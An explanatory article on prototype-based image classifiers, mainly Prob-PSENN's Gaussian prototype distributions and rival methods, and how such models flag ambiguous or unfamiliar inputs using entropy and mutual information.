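# Using prototype distributions to flag unreliable predictions and explanations

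## How prototype classifiers decide and explain, and how both can fail

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. The most accurate image classifiers are neural networks, which use so many learned numbers that nobody can read a reason for the answer from them. A prototype classifier is a neural network with a final stage that people can read. It compares the input with a small set of learned typical examples, called prototypes, and uses those comparisons to pick a class. It then shows the examples as its explanation, as in "this is a 6 because it resembles these 6s." Researchers hope such models will suit work like medical diagnosis, where a person has to check an answer before acting on it.

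A prototype classifier may predict the wrong class, or the examples it shows as an explanation may not closely resemble the input, and one can happen without the other. Some recent methods try to measure these two risks separately by giving each class a probability distribution over possible prototypes instead of a fixed set. These methods are easiest to understand by starting with the fixed-set model they modify.

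### From a handwritten digit to an answer

The older approach was to train an opaque network and then fit an explanation to it. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) objected that this can produce several convincing but conflicting explanations of one decision, none of them the true reason. They instead built the explanation into the network and tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits.

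One of their test images shows a 6. The encoder, the first part of the network, turns the image's 784 pixel values into a list of 40 numbers. This list is a point in the latent space, where the network measures how alike two images are. The model also has 15 prototypes, which are points in the same space. Training sets their positions along with the rest of the model. The next layer computes the squared distance from the encoded 6 to each prototype and outputs only these 15 distances.

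The model converts the distances into ten class scores using a grid of learned weights, one for each pair of prototype and digit class. Three of the prototypes look like 6s, and their weights for the class "6" are −11.12, −10.56 and −11.20. The score for "6" therefore falls sharply as an image gets farther from those three. Finally, the softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which produces ten positive numbers that sum to 1. The model assigned this image a 99.99% probability of being a 6.

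The explanation uses the same 15 distances. Because prototypes and encoded images share a latent space, a decoder trained to turn points in that space back into images can also draw the prototypes. The user sees each drawing with its distance from the input. For this image, the three nearest prototypes were the three 6s, which differ in angle and in where the loop closes, and one was much nearer than the other two.

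Training has to produce recognisable prototypes as well as accurate predictions. Besides the usual penalties for wrong classes and bad reconstructions, Li and colleagues added one term that pulls every prototype towards some training example and another that pulls every training example towards some prototype. When they removed both terms from a model of car images, the decoded prototypes stopped looking like cars. With both terms, the prototype classifier was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network of similar complexity, scoring 99.22% against 99.23% on MNIST and 93.5% against 94.2% on the cars.

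There is a simpler version, with one prototype per class and weights fixed so that each distance counts only against its own class. If $z$ is the encoded input and $r_k$ the prototype of class $k$, then

$$d_k = \lVert z - r_k \rVert^2, \qquad p_k = \frac{\exp(-d_k)}{\sum_j \exp(-d_j)},$$

and the nearest prototype always wins. The explanation is the set of decoded prototypes with their distances $d_k$.

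Decoders work well on digits but badly on photographs, so *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) dropped the decoder and made each prototype a part of an image. In its model, ProtoPNet, a prototype is the latent code of a patch from a training photograph, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and the network searches a new photograph for the patch that matches it best. Most later designs build on ProtoPNet. *ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) returned to whole-example prototypes, keeping a decoder but regularising the latent space so that prototypes decode cleanly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, ProtoVAE classified 84.6% of images correctly and ProtoPNet 67.8%, with the same small encoder. The comparison comes from the ProtoVAE paper itself and uses images very different from the fine-grained bird photographs that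 ProtoPNet was made for, though *Engram Memory Network* (2026) also reports that patch-based models give poorly aligned explanations on CIFAR-10. Prob-PSENN, the main method discussed below, also uses whole examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks* (Vadillo, Santana and colleagues, 2024) uses them so that training can move the prototypes freely, whereas a patch prototype has to be a copy of something in the training data.

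### One set of distances, two ways to fail

All these models are attractive because their explanations show quantities used in the calculation. But a model can give a good answer with a bad explanation, or the reverse, because the softmax and the reader use the distances differently. The reader wants to know whether the nearest prototype is close to the input. The softmax probabilities depend only on how much closer that prototype is than the other prototypes, so adding 50 to every distance leaves them unchanged.

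The algebra is short. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, who used the same formula to learn classes from a handful of examples, expanded the square:

$$\lVert z - r_k \rVert^2 = \lVert z \rVert^2 - 2\, r_k \cdot z + \lVert r_k \rVert^2.$$

The term $\lVert z \rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels. The remaining score is linear in $z$, so it keeps growing as the input moves away in the right direction. If the prototype of a 3 is at position 0 on a line and the prototype of a 5 is at position 2, an input at 0 has squared distances of 0 and 4 and gets "3" with a probability of 98.2%. An input at −10 has squared distances of 100 and 144. It resembles the prototype of a 3 far less, but its probability of "3" is higher, at practically 100%.

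Other designs handle inputs far from every prototype better. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, point out that many prototype models first convert each distance into a similarity that approaches zero as the distance grows. When an input is far from every prototype, all the similarities are close to zero, so the class scores are nearly equal and the softmax spreads its probability almost evenly. This helps only to the extent that the encoder places unusual inputs far from the prototypes.

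Learned weights can also make explanations misleading. Saralajew and colleagues found that PIPNet, a part-based bird classifier, had an average weight of 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay, so a weaker resemblance to a blue jay can count for more than a stronger one to a green jay. The digit model of Li and colleagues has a milder version of this problem. One of its prototypes looks like a 2, but its weight for the class "2" is −2.69, while its weights for "7" and "8" are −4.82 and −4.14. A user who judges the prototype by its appearance will misread what it contributes. Leaving prototypes out of the display can also mislead users. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two hypothetical penguins that share a top prototype but are classified as different species.

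Using one prototype per class with fixed weights solves the problem of weights but not the problem of relative distance. It also doesn't make closeness in the latent space match what a person would call resemblance, because the encoder that defines closeness is still an opaque network.

### Four digits

The examples below compare the four combinations, using invented distances for a model with one prototype per digit. In this model, a well-written digit usually lies within about 5 of its own prototype, and all the prototypes not listed are much farther away.

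| Image | Nearest prototype | Next nearest | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clean 6 | 6, at 1 | 5, at 12 | right | sound |
| A 7 with almost no top stroke | 1, at 1 | 7, at 9 | wrong | sound |
| A 7 with a bar through the stem | 7, at 30 | 1, at 42 | right | poor |
| A 5 smeared by the scanner | 3, at 100 | 5, at 144 | wrong | poor |

The model reports its answer with a probability above 99.9% in every row, so the probability is no help in telling them apart.

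No score computed from prototype distances could have flagged the 7 without a top stroke, because its distances look just like those of the clean 6. The picture of a 1 really does resemble the ink on the page, and a person shown both would probably make the same mistake. The barred 7 is classified correctly, but the user sees an example that does not represent what was written. The model's only 7 has no bar, and it is chosen because every other prototype is even farther away. A distance of 30 would have revealed the poor match to anyone who knew that 5 was normal. *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) lists a related way these models can fail a human reader, which is to reach the correct class through unrelated prototypes. The model misclassifies the smeared 5 with near-certainty and shows the user a meaningless picture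 as the explanation.

### Ambiguity, novelty and the option of not answering

Ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty, arises when an input fits several classes, and none of those four images is ambiguous in this sense. The standard example is a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, and Vadillo and colleagues show one from MNIST that lies about equally close to prototypes of both classes. Novelty, or epistemic uncertainty, arises when the model has seen too little like the input, as with the smeared 5. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds, describes aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true class probabilities perfectly, though an extra measurement can sometimes reduce it. For a digit, that measurement might be the rest of the postcode.

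Researchers define epistemic uncertainty in conflicting ways. *Position* (2025), a critique of how they use uncertainty terms, shows that when belief is split between two opposite models, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under one published definition and close to zero under another. A novelty score therefore means little unless its formula is stated.

An out-of-distribution input is a type of input that does not appear in the training data, such as a picture of a shoe given to a digit classifier. The boundary is not sharp. Vadillo and colleagues found digits in the MNIST test set so odd that they might count as out-of-distribution.

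A model that can recognise a doubtful case can reject it, which means withholding the output. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea to 1970 and separate rejection for ambiguity from rejection for novelty. The usual rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) also uses, rejects any case whose highest class probability falls below a threshold. That rule suits an image that could be a 4 or a 9, but it would accept all four digits in the table.

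Deferral goes further and passes the case to a person or another system. According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), a case should ideally go to the person whenever that person's chance of being right exceeds the highest class probability. This rule requires the true probabilities. If it used the reported ones, the smeared 5 would never go to a person, because the classifier gives "3" a probability close to 1.

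Rejection and deferral both reduce coverage, the share of inputs on which the model still gives an output. A model that withholds ten answers in every hundred has a coverage of 90%. Accuracy on the remaining ninety should rise if the model withheld the answers most likely to be wrong. Since a model can always raise its accuracy by answering less, neither accuracy nor coverage means much without the other.

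Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge a score without choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that the score ranks a random bad case above a random good one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. If a novelty score separates shoes from digits with an AUROC of 0.9, the shoe gets the higher score in nine out of ten random pairs of a shoe and a digit.

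### What a fixed prototype cannot report

The barred 7 was at a distance of 30, but another equally accurate training run might have produced a barred 7 as the prototype, and the same image would then have been at a distance of 3. A model with fixed prototypes gives only the distance that results from its own training run. It cannot show how much the distances would change under other prototypes that work equally well, so the user cannot tell whether an explanation is solid or an accident of training.

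Equally accurate prototype classifiers that explain their decisions differently are easy to find. Vadillo and colleagues trained Li and colleagues' prototype classifier on K-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, with 10, 15, 30 and 50 prototypes. Average accuracy stayed between 90.9% and 91.2%, so it gives no reason to prefer any of the four sets of prototypes, though each would show the user different pictures. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) computed families of ProtoPNets with nearly equal performance. When they removed one prototype from a model, they found a replacement in the same family that performed about as well but put roughly twice as much weight on another, fairly different prototype. The models in each family share an encoder and a set of prototypes and differ only in their weights, so this work shows that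 equally good models can reason differently but leaves open how much the prototypes themselves could vary.

Prob-PSENN addresses that question by learning, for each class, a distribution over where the prototype may lie. An input therefore has a spread of distances to each class, instead of the single distance it would have in a model with fixed prototypes.

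## Learning a distribution over prototypes

Prob-PSENN keeps most of the simple model described above: one prototype per class, squared Euclidean distances, and a softmax in which each distance counts only against its own class. The difference is that the prototype of class $k$ has no fixed position. Vadillo and colleagues give it a Gaussian distribution in the latent space,

$$r_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

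The mean $\mu_k$ is the centre of the distribution, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ sets how far the prototype tends to lie from that centre in each direction. To classify an image, the model encodes it, draws one prototype for every class, and turns the encoded image's distances to the prototypes into class probabilities. It then repeats the draw many times and averages the probabilities. The encoder runs only once per image, so each extra draw requires little computation beyond ten distance calculations.

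With one Gaussian per class, there is no need to choose how many prototypes each class gets. If people write 7s in more ways than they write 1s, the Gaussian for 7 should be wider than the one for 1. Each Gaussian has a full covariance matrix, which also records which latent features vary together. In a 40-dimensional latent space, this matrix takes 820 numbers per class, in addition to the 40 for the mean.

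The final layer is fixed during training at $W = -I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so the score of class $k$ is $-d_k$.

### What each loss prevents

Training adjusts the encoder $e$, the decoder $g$ and the ten Gaussians together, by gradient descent on a weighted sum of losses, $\mathcal{L} = \tau_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} + \tau_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{REC}} + \tau_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{INT}}$. For training images $x$ with labels $y$, and $S$ random sets of prototypes $R_1, \dots, R_S$, the three terms are

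$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_y(x; R_s),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REC}} = \sum_{x} \lVert x - g(e(x)) \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{INT}} = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log \mathcal{N}\big(e(x); \mu_y, \Sigma_y\big).$$

The classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ penalises a low probability for the right class, and it is the only term that keeps the 4s apart from the 9s. Because it averages over draws, it also discourages Gaussians so wide that their prototypes often land among another class's images. Each draw can be written as $\mu_k + A_k\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $A_k A_k^\top = \Sigma_k$, so gradient descent can train $\mu_k$ and $A_k$ like ordinary weights.

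The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{REC}}$ penalises differences between an image and its decoded copy. Without it, the encoder could keep only the information needed to classify the digit and discard slant, stroke width and other details that distinguish one 6 from another. The decoder would then lack the information needed to produce a recognisable prototype.

The interpretability loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{INT}}$ is low when each class's Gaussian lies where the encoder places that class's images. A model can classify well without this, because the softmax depends only on differences between distances. Ten fixed prototypes in 40 dimensions could all move together in any of at least 31 independent directions without changing any class probability. They could end up far from every encoded training image, and the decoder would then turn them into shapes that don't look like digits. Prob-PSENN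 uses one density to prevent this, while Li, Liu and colleagues needed two loss terms.

The encoder and decoder form a variational autoencoder, or VAE, which adds a fourth penalty. A VAE encodes each image as a small Gaussian cloud instead of a point and decodes a random point from that cloud. The penalty, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, applies when the clouds differ from a standard Gaussian shared by all images. This prevents gaps in the latent space. An ordinary autoencoder learns to decode only the points to which it maps training images, but randomly drawn prototypes mostly fall between those points. When Vadillo and colleagues replaced the VAE with an ordinary autoencoder, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. The prototypes still looked good in a 10-dimensional latent space but deteriorated in a 40-dimensional one.

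The interpretability loss trains the encoder as well as the Gaussians, and a density has no upper limit. The loss would therefore keep falling if the encoder squeezed all the 6s towards one point and their Gaussian shrank with them. The reconstruction loss counteracts this, because identical codes cannot decode into different 6s. Vadillo and colleagues also clip the interpretability loss to the range from −1 to 1,000 to keep training stable, so further shrinking does not lower the loss once it reaches −1.

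They set the weights to 1 for classification, 10 for reconstruction and 0.05 each for the interpretability loss and the VAE's penalty. The network is small, with four convolutional layers and a fifth that sets the number of latent dimensions. They trained it with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001, in batches of 128 images. They made 100 passes through the greyscale datasets and 30 through SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers. They held back a tenth of the training data for validation.

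### Accuracy without rejection

The fairest test of prototype distributions compares Prob-PSENN with the same network using fixed prototypes. Vadillo and colleagues ran this test on MNIST, K-MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The figures below are average accuracies over five runs, with 10 prototypes or prototype distributions and 40 latent dimensions.

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | K-MNIST |
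|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prototypes, original 2017 network | 99.0% | 90.2% | 91.1% |
| Fixed prototypes, Prob-PSENN's network | 99.42% | 91.94% | 96.79% |
| Prob-PSENN | 99.38% | 91.98% | 96.61% |

Prob-PSENN scores more than five points higher than the original network on K-MNIST. The gain comes from the newer network and training procedure, because fixed prototypes do just as well with them (middle row). All three differences between the last two rows are below 0.2 points, so the distributions neither improve accuracy nor noticeably harm it when the model answers every input. Accuracy rises when the model withholds its most uncertain answers.

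Prob-PSENN was also competitive on two harder datasets. It classified 92.1% of SVHN images correctly, compared with 92.2% for ProtoVAE and 88.6% for ProtoPNet. On E-MNIST, which has 47 classes of handwritten digits and letters, it reached 89%. None of these datasets resembles the photographs or medical scans that users might most want explained.

The size of the latent space is one obstacle to using the method on such images. Vadillo and colleagues found it difficult to model prototype distributions in very high-dimensional spaces, so they used relatively few dimensions, whereas the ProtoVAE in their comparison had 256. One possible reason for the difficulty is that the size of a Gaussian's full covariance matrix grows with the square of the dimension. The matrix has 820 distinct entries in 40 dimensions and 32,896 in 256, and MNIST has only about 6,000 training images per digit from which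 to estimate them.

Random prototypes also become poor matches for the input as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the encoded images of a class have a variance of 1 in every direction. In 40 dimensions, a typical image lies at a squared distance of 40 from the class mean, 80 from a random prototype, and about 46 from the nearest of a hundred random prototypes. In 256 dimensions, the squared distance is 256 to the mean and about 420 to the nearest of a hundred prototypes. The user would see a hundred plausible members of the class, none of them much like the input. Real encodings usually vary mainly in a few directions, which weakens the effect.

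### Other ways to attach a distribution

Several other prototype models use probability distributions, but the distributions describe different things.

| Model | What the distribution describes | What sets its spread | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prob-PSENN | where a whole-image prototype lies | the variety of the class's encoded images | decoded drawings of randomly drawn prototypes |
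| MGProto | where patch features lie around a prototype | a constant chosen in advance | patches of training photographs |
| ProtoDistVAE | where encoded images lie around a prototype | a constant, 1 in every direction | a decoded prototype and a reconstruction of the input |
| HyperPG | the angle between a patch and a reference direction | one learned number per prototype | the closest training patches |

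Only Prob-PSENN draws prototypes at random when it makes a prediction. The other three keep their prototypes fixed and use the distribution to score how well an input fits those prototypes.

**MGProto** applies the idea to parts of images. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling*, start from ProtoPNet, whose encoder produces a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the photograph. They give each class ten prototypes, and each prototype $p_m^c$ is the mean of a Gaussian over feature vectors. If $F_{ij}$ is the feature vector at position $(i,j)$, the fit between an image and a class is

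$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \pi_m^c \, \max_{i,j}\, \mathcal{N}(F_{ij};\, p_m^c, \Sigma), \qquad \sum_m \pi_m^c = 1.$$

The weights $\pi_m^c$ express how much each prototype matters to its class. With $C$ equally common classes, the model then computes

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} p(x \mid c), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{\sum_{c'} p(x \mid c')}.$$

A low $p(x)$ means the image fits no class well, and Wang and colleagues use it to reject unfamiliar images. An ordinary softmax provides no equivalent measure. $p(x \mid c)$ is a score computed from densities rather than a density over images, because it keeps only the best-matching patch for each prototype.

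In one of their examples, a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow, the correct class scored 0.891 and the runner-up, the Tennessee warbler, scored 0.104. The scores for all 200 bird species added up to 2.429, so the formula gives the sparrow a probability of about 37%. Most of the remaining 63% comes from many species with tiny scores.

The covariance $\Sigma$ is fixed at $1/2\pi$ in every direction, which makes the peak of the Gaussian exactly 1 and reduces the density to $\exp(-\pi\lVert F_{ij} - p_m^c\rVert^2)$. Each component is therefore a fixed function of the squared distance to its prototype, and the model doesn't learn how widely patches vary around any one prototype. It captures variety within a class only through the positions and weights of the ten means.

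To learn them, Wang and colleagues modify expectation–maximisation (EM), the standard algorithm for fitting Gaussian mixtures. They store recent patch features $f_n$ for each class in a memory bank, 800 per class for the bird photographs. The E-step computes the share of each feature that belongs to each prototype:

$$\gamma_{nm} = \frac{\pi_m \mathcal{N}(f_n; p_m, \Sigma)}{\sum_{m'} \pi_{m'} \mathcal{N}(f_n; p_{m'}, \Sigma)}.$$

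The usual M-step would move each prototype to the average of the features, weighted by these shares, so several prototypes of a class could settle on the same part of the bird. The modified M-step subtracts a penalty that grows as two prototypes of the same class get closer, and finds the new means by gradient descent. The weight $\pi_m$ becomes the average share. The algorithm runs three of these rounds at a time, then holds the mixtures fixed while gradient descent updates the network. With the penalty, the average distance between prototypes of the same class rose from 0.06 to 0.15, and accuracy rose from 81.2% to 82.2%.

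At the end of training, MGProto replaces each mean with the feature vector of its best-matching training patch, so the user sees part of a real photograph. The same step sharply reduces ProtoPNet's accuracy, because its prototypes often lie far from any real patch. MGProto avoids this drop because its means are already close to averages of real patches. With a ResNet-34 encoder, a common medium-sized network, MGProto reached 82.2% accuracy on the bird photographs, while ProtoPNet reached 72.4%. Part of that gap comes from two extra training losses unrelated to the Gaussians, without which MGProto scored 79.6%. Wang and colleagues expect problems on datasets with very many classes, such as ImageNet with its thousand, because prototypes of different classes would start to look alike.

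**ProtoDistVAE** builds on ProtoVAE and again works with whole images. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method, which was developed partly for German railways, where a camera on a train has to tell people from trains and recognise objects that are neither. Each prototype $\phi_k$ is the centre of a Gaussian with variance 1. A Kullback–Leibler penalty pulls each image's latent distribution towards the nearest Gaussian of the correct class.

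ProtoVAE's similarity score changes steeply near a prototype. This can pull images onto the prototype itself, and images that share a code can't be reconstructed separately. The "enclosing" loss from Orglmeister and colleagues replaces this score with $-(d_k/\alpha)^\beta$, where $d_k$ is the plain distance to the prototype. When $\beta \ge 2$, the pull weakens as an image approaches the prototype, so images stay within a region but can spread out inside it. The experiments use $\alpha = \beta = 2$, which makes the score $-d_k^2/4$, a scaled version of the rule in Prob-PSENN.

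ProtoDistVAE also checks how well its decoder reconstructs the input. This can catch an unfamiliar object that happens to land near a prototype, because the decoder has learned to reconstruct only people and trains and will probably do badly on anything else. The model measures the reconstruction error with LPIPS, which compares images using a pretrained network tuned to human judgements of similarity. The main version rescales this error and a distance score and uses the larger, so either a large distance or a bad reconstruction can mark the image as unfamiliar.

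This design works best when the images in a class are similar. ProtoDistVAE classified 99.5% of the railway images correctly. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, its accuracy was 48.8%, while the other methods compared scored between 71.7% and 80.5%. Its decoded prototypes were clear for digits and railway images but less expressive for the varied photographs of CIFAR-10. Orglmeister and colleagues found no latent size that suited every dataset, because too few dimensions lose information and too many make it hard to assign images clearly to prototypes.

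**HyperPG** changes the geometry. Li, Rudolf and colleagues, in *HyperPG*, ignore the length of each feature vector and keep only its direction, which places all vectors on the surface of a sphere in many dimensions. Similarity is then the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A HyperPG prototype consists of an anchor direction $a$, a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and it scores a patch $z$ by the density of its cosine under a Gaussian cut off at −1 and 1:

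$$s(z) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\cos(z,a);\, \mu, \sigma)}{G(1; \mu,\sigma) - G(-1; \mu,\sigma)},$$

where $G$ is the cumulative distribution of the Gaussian. If $\mu = 1$, the prototype responds most to patches that point the same way as the anchor. If $\mu = 0.5$, it responds to every direction 60 degrees away, which forms a ring. One ring covers directions that would otherwise need a great many point prototypes, at the cost of two extra numbers. It also makes the explanation harder to read, because two patches on opposite sides of a ring can score equally well without being close to each other.

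*Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a simpler, related method that models each class as a mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions, which are round bumps on a sphere. The number of bumps varies by class, but they all have the same width.

On the bird photographs, the choice of geometry affected accuracy more than the use of distributions did. With ProtoPNet's elaborate training schedule and a ResNet-50 encoder, plain cosine prototypes reached 78.5%, HyperPG 77.8% and ordinary Euclidean prototypes 73.9%. Gaussian prototypes in Euclidean space reached 6.4% with this encoder but 75.7% with another. Under a simpler schedule, HyperPG reached 74.3%, cosine prototypes 71.7%, and the Gaussian and Euclidean versions both about 61%.

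In an earlier version of the work, *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning*, Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2025) reported 73.0% accuracy for Gaussian prototypes and 36.2% for Euclidean ones on photographs of cars. The later version reports 75.4% for the Euclidean prototypes on the same dataset, which removes the Gaussians' advantage. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, also trained a ProtoPNet with round Gaussians and found it less accurate than the original on all three of their datasets, by 1.8 points on pets, 2.5 on birds and 10 on flowers. Along with the comparison in Prob-PSENN's own network, these results give little reason to adopt prototype distributions for accuracy alone. Their value has to come from what they add to the explanation and from the warnings they make possible.

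### Many draws or only the mean

A model with learned Gaussians could still use only their means as prototypes. Vadillo and colleagues criticise MGProto for doing this, because it limits the model to one fixed set again. Prob-PSENN samples its prototypes instead, so it has more of them to use in an explanation. It can show the nearest sampled prototypes of the predicted class as the best evidence for its answer, the nearest prototypes of another class as counterarguments, and the farthest prototypes of the predicted class as examples of other forms the same digit can take.

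The choice also affects the prediction. For example, in a one-dimensional latent space, suppose the prototype of class A has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the prototype of class B has mean 4 and standard deviation 3, and an input lies at 2.5.

- Using only the means, the squared distances are 6.25 to A and 2.25 to B, and the softmax gives B a probability of 98%.
- Averaging over random prototypes, as Prob-PSENN does, gives B about 52%.
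- Comparing the two densities at 2.5, as a Gaussian mixture with learned spreads would, gives B 87%.

The last two figures differ because a wide spread works in opposite ways. In the density comparison, it makes a distant input less surprising. In Prob-PSENN, it puts many of B's prototypes far from the input, since

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - r_k\rVert^2 = \lVert z - \mu_k\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_k,$$

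where the trace $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_k$ is the sum of the variances in all directions. A class with more varied members is therefore farther from every input, on average, than its mean alone would suggest. The near-identical accuracies in the table above suggest that this rarely changes the answer on the datasets tested, perhaps because training shapes the encoder and the spreads together.

Sampling also makes the explanations harder for readers to interpret. The nearest of a thousand draws will usually lie closer to the input than the nearest of ten, even though the model is the same, so readers cannot interpret the distance without knowing the number of draws. The nearest picture shows that the class contains something like the input, but it does little to show how typical the input is. The pictures are also synthetic outputs of the decoder, while MGProto shows patches that readers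 can trace to a real photograph.

Vadillo and colleagues also reject comparing the input with the whole prototype distribution at once. The resulting similarity might work well for classification, but it would not correspond to any particular prototype that a user could look at.

### What the spread means

The width of a prototype distribution looks like a measure of how unsure the model is about the prototype. In Prob-PSENN it is mostly something else, and the reason lies in the interpretability loss. For a fixed encoder, the Gaussian that minimises this loss has

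$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i} z_i, \qquad \Sigma_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i} (z_i - \mu_k)(z_i - \mu_k)^\top,$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_{n_k}$ are the encoded training images of class $k$. These are simply the average and the covariance of the class's own images. The spread therefore measures how much the members of the class differ from one another, and a random prototype is an invented member of the class.

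More data need not shrink the spread of a prototype distribution. Suppose that the encoded 7s vary along one latent direction with a standard deviation of 2. A Gaussian fitted to them will have a standard deviation of about 2, whether there are 100 images or 10,000. A Bayesian model would instead treat the centre of the class as unknown and compute a posterior, which is a distribution over its plausible values given the data. With little prior information, the standard deviation of that posterior is $2/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ images. It falls from 0.2 with 100 images to 0.02 with 10,000, because more images reduce uncertainty about the average 7 but not the variation among 7s.

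The difference could be misleading for a rare class. A posterior is widest where data are scarcest, but a Gaussian fitted to few images tends to be slightly too narrow. With five images, its variance averages only 80% of the true value. With 40 or fewer images in 40 dimensions, it has no width in at least one direction. A narrow prototype distribution can therefore mean either that the class is uniform or that there were too few training images to estimate how much it varies.

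In a trained model, spread matches variety only approximately, because the other losses also affect the Gaussians. The classification loss generally favours narrower ones. If every class has the same covariance, random draws add noise to the scores without changing the average difference between any two distances, and this noise raises the average loss. The encoder also changes during training and can stretch or compress the whole latent space, so a standard deviation of 2 is meaningful only when compared with other distances in the same model.

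If a tenth of the training 7s had bars, some of the random prototypes should have them too, and the image of a barred 7 would lie close to at least a few. If no training 7 had a bar, the draws would rarely if ever include one, and the image would stay far from its class however many prototypes the model drew. The spread of the draws does not measure how far the Gaussian itself would move if someone retrained the network from a different starting point.

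A Bayesian version could separate the two kinds of spread by placing a distribution over $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$. In the one-dimensional case with a known variance $\sigma^2$, little prior information and $n$ examples of the class, a new member would have variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/n$. The $\sigma^2$ term is the variation within the class, and the $\sigma^2/n$ term is uncertainty about the class mean, which shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. Vadillo and colleagues plan to develop a Bayesian version in future work because they think it would give their uncertainty measures a stronger theoretical basis. They also suggest placing distributions over the rest of the network's weights, which would account for uncertainty about the encoder.

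## Measuring uncertainty in the prediction

Prob-PSENN's class probabilities are averages over many random sets of prototypes, and different sets of predictions can produce the same average. If an image gets a 50% probability of being a 4 and a 50% probability of being a 9, every sampled set of prototypes may have given each digit about 50%, or half the sets may have strongly favored 4 and the other half 9. Disagreement between sets is a poor sign of novelty in a prototype model, although the usual scores treat it as one and treat doubt shared by all the sets as a sign of ambiguity.

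*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the distinction with a weather forecaster. She may be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may estimate it at 20% from very little data. A single probability cannot show that difference, so the usual scores need several samples.

### Three scores from one set of samples

To classify an input, the model computes class probabilities $p^{(n)}$ for each of $N$ sampled sets of prototypes and averages them to get its prediction, $\bar p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n p^{(n)}$. Computing the uncertainty scores takes three more steps.

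1. Compute the entropy of $\bar p$, called the total entropy.
2. Compute the entropy of each $p^{(n)}$ separately and average the results, which gives the expected entropy.
3. Subtract the expected entropy from the total entropy. The difference is the mutual information.

The entropy of a list of probabilities is $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, measured in bits. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when two classes have half each. The three scores therefore satisfy

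$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} H\big(p^{(n)}\big)}_{\text{expected}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

Mutual information measures how much, on average, the predicted class depends on which set of prototypes the model draws. It is zero when all the sets give the same probabilities, and it is never negative.

Four samples and two classes are enough to show the calculation. The second column lists the probability of the first class under each sample.

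| Case | Four samples | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unsure | 0.60, 0.40, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Confident but opposed | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The averaged prediction is the same in both cases, with an entropy of 1 bit. In the first case, a sample with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40 has an entropy of 0.971 bits, and one with 0.55 and 0.45 has 0.993. The average of the four is 0.982, which leaves 0.018 bits of mutual information. In the second case, every sample has an entropy of only 0.081 bits, so almost all of the total entropy comes from disagreement between the samples.

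Vadillo and colleagues use expected entropy to measure ambiguity and mutual information to measure novelty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes this split as standard for choosing new training data, withholding predictions and detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, still teaches it. Vadillo and colleagues also divide each score by the largest entropy possible for the number of classes. For ten digits, the maximum is 3.32 bits, so a prediction split evenly between 4 and 9 scores 0.30 out of 1 for ambiguity.

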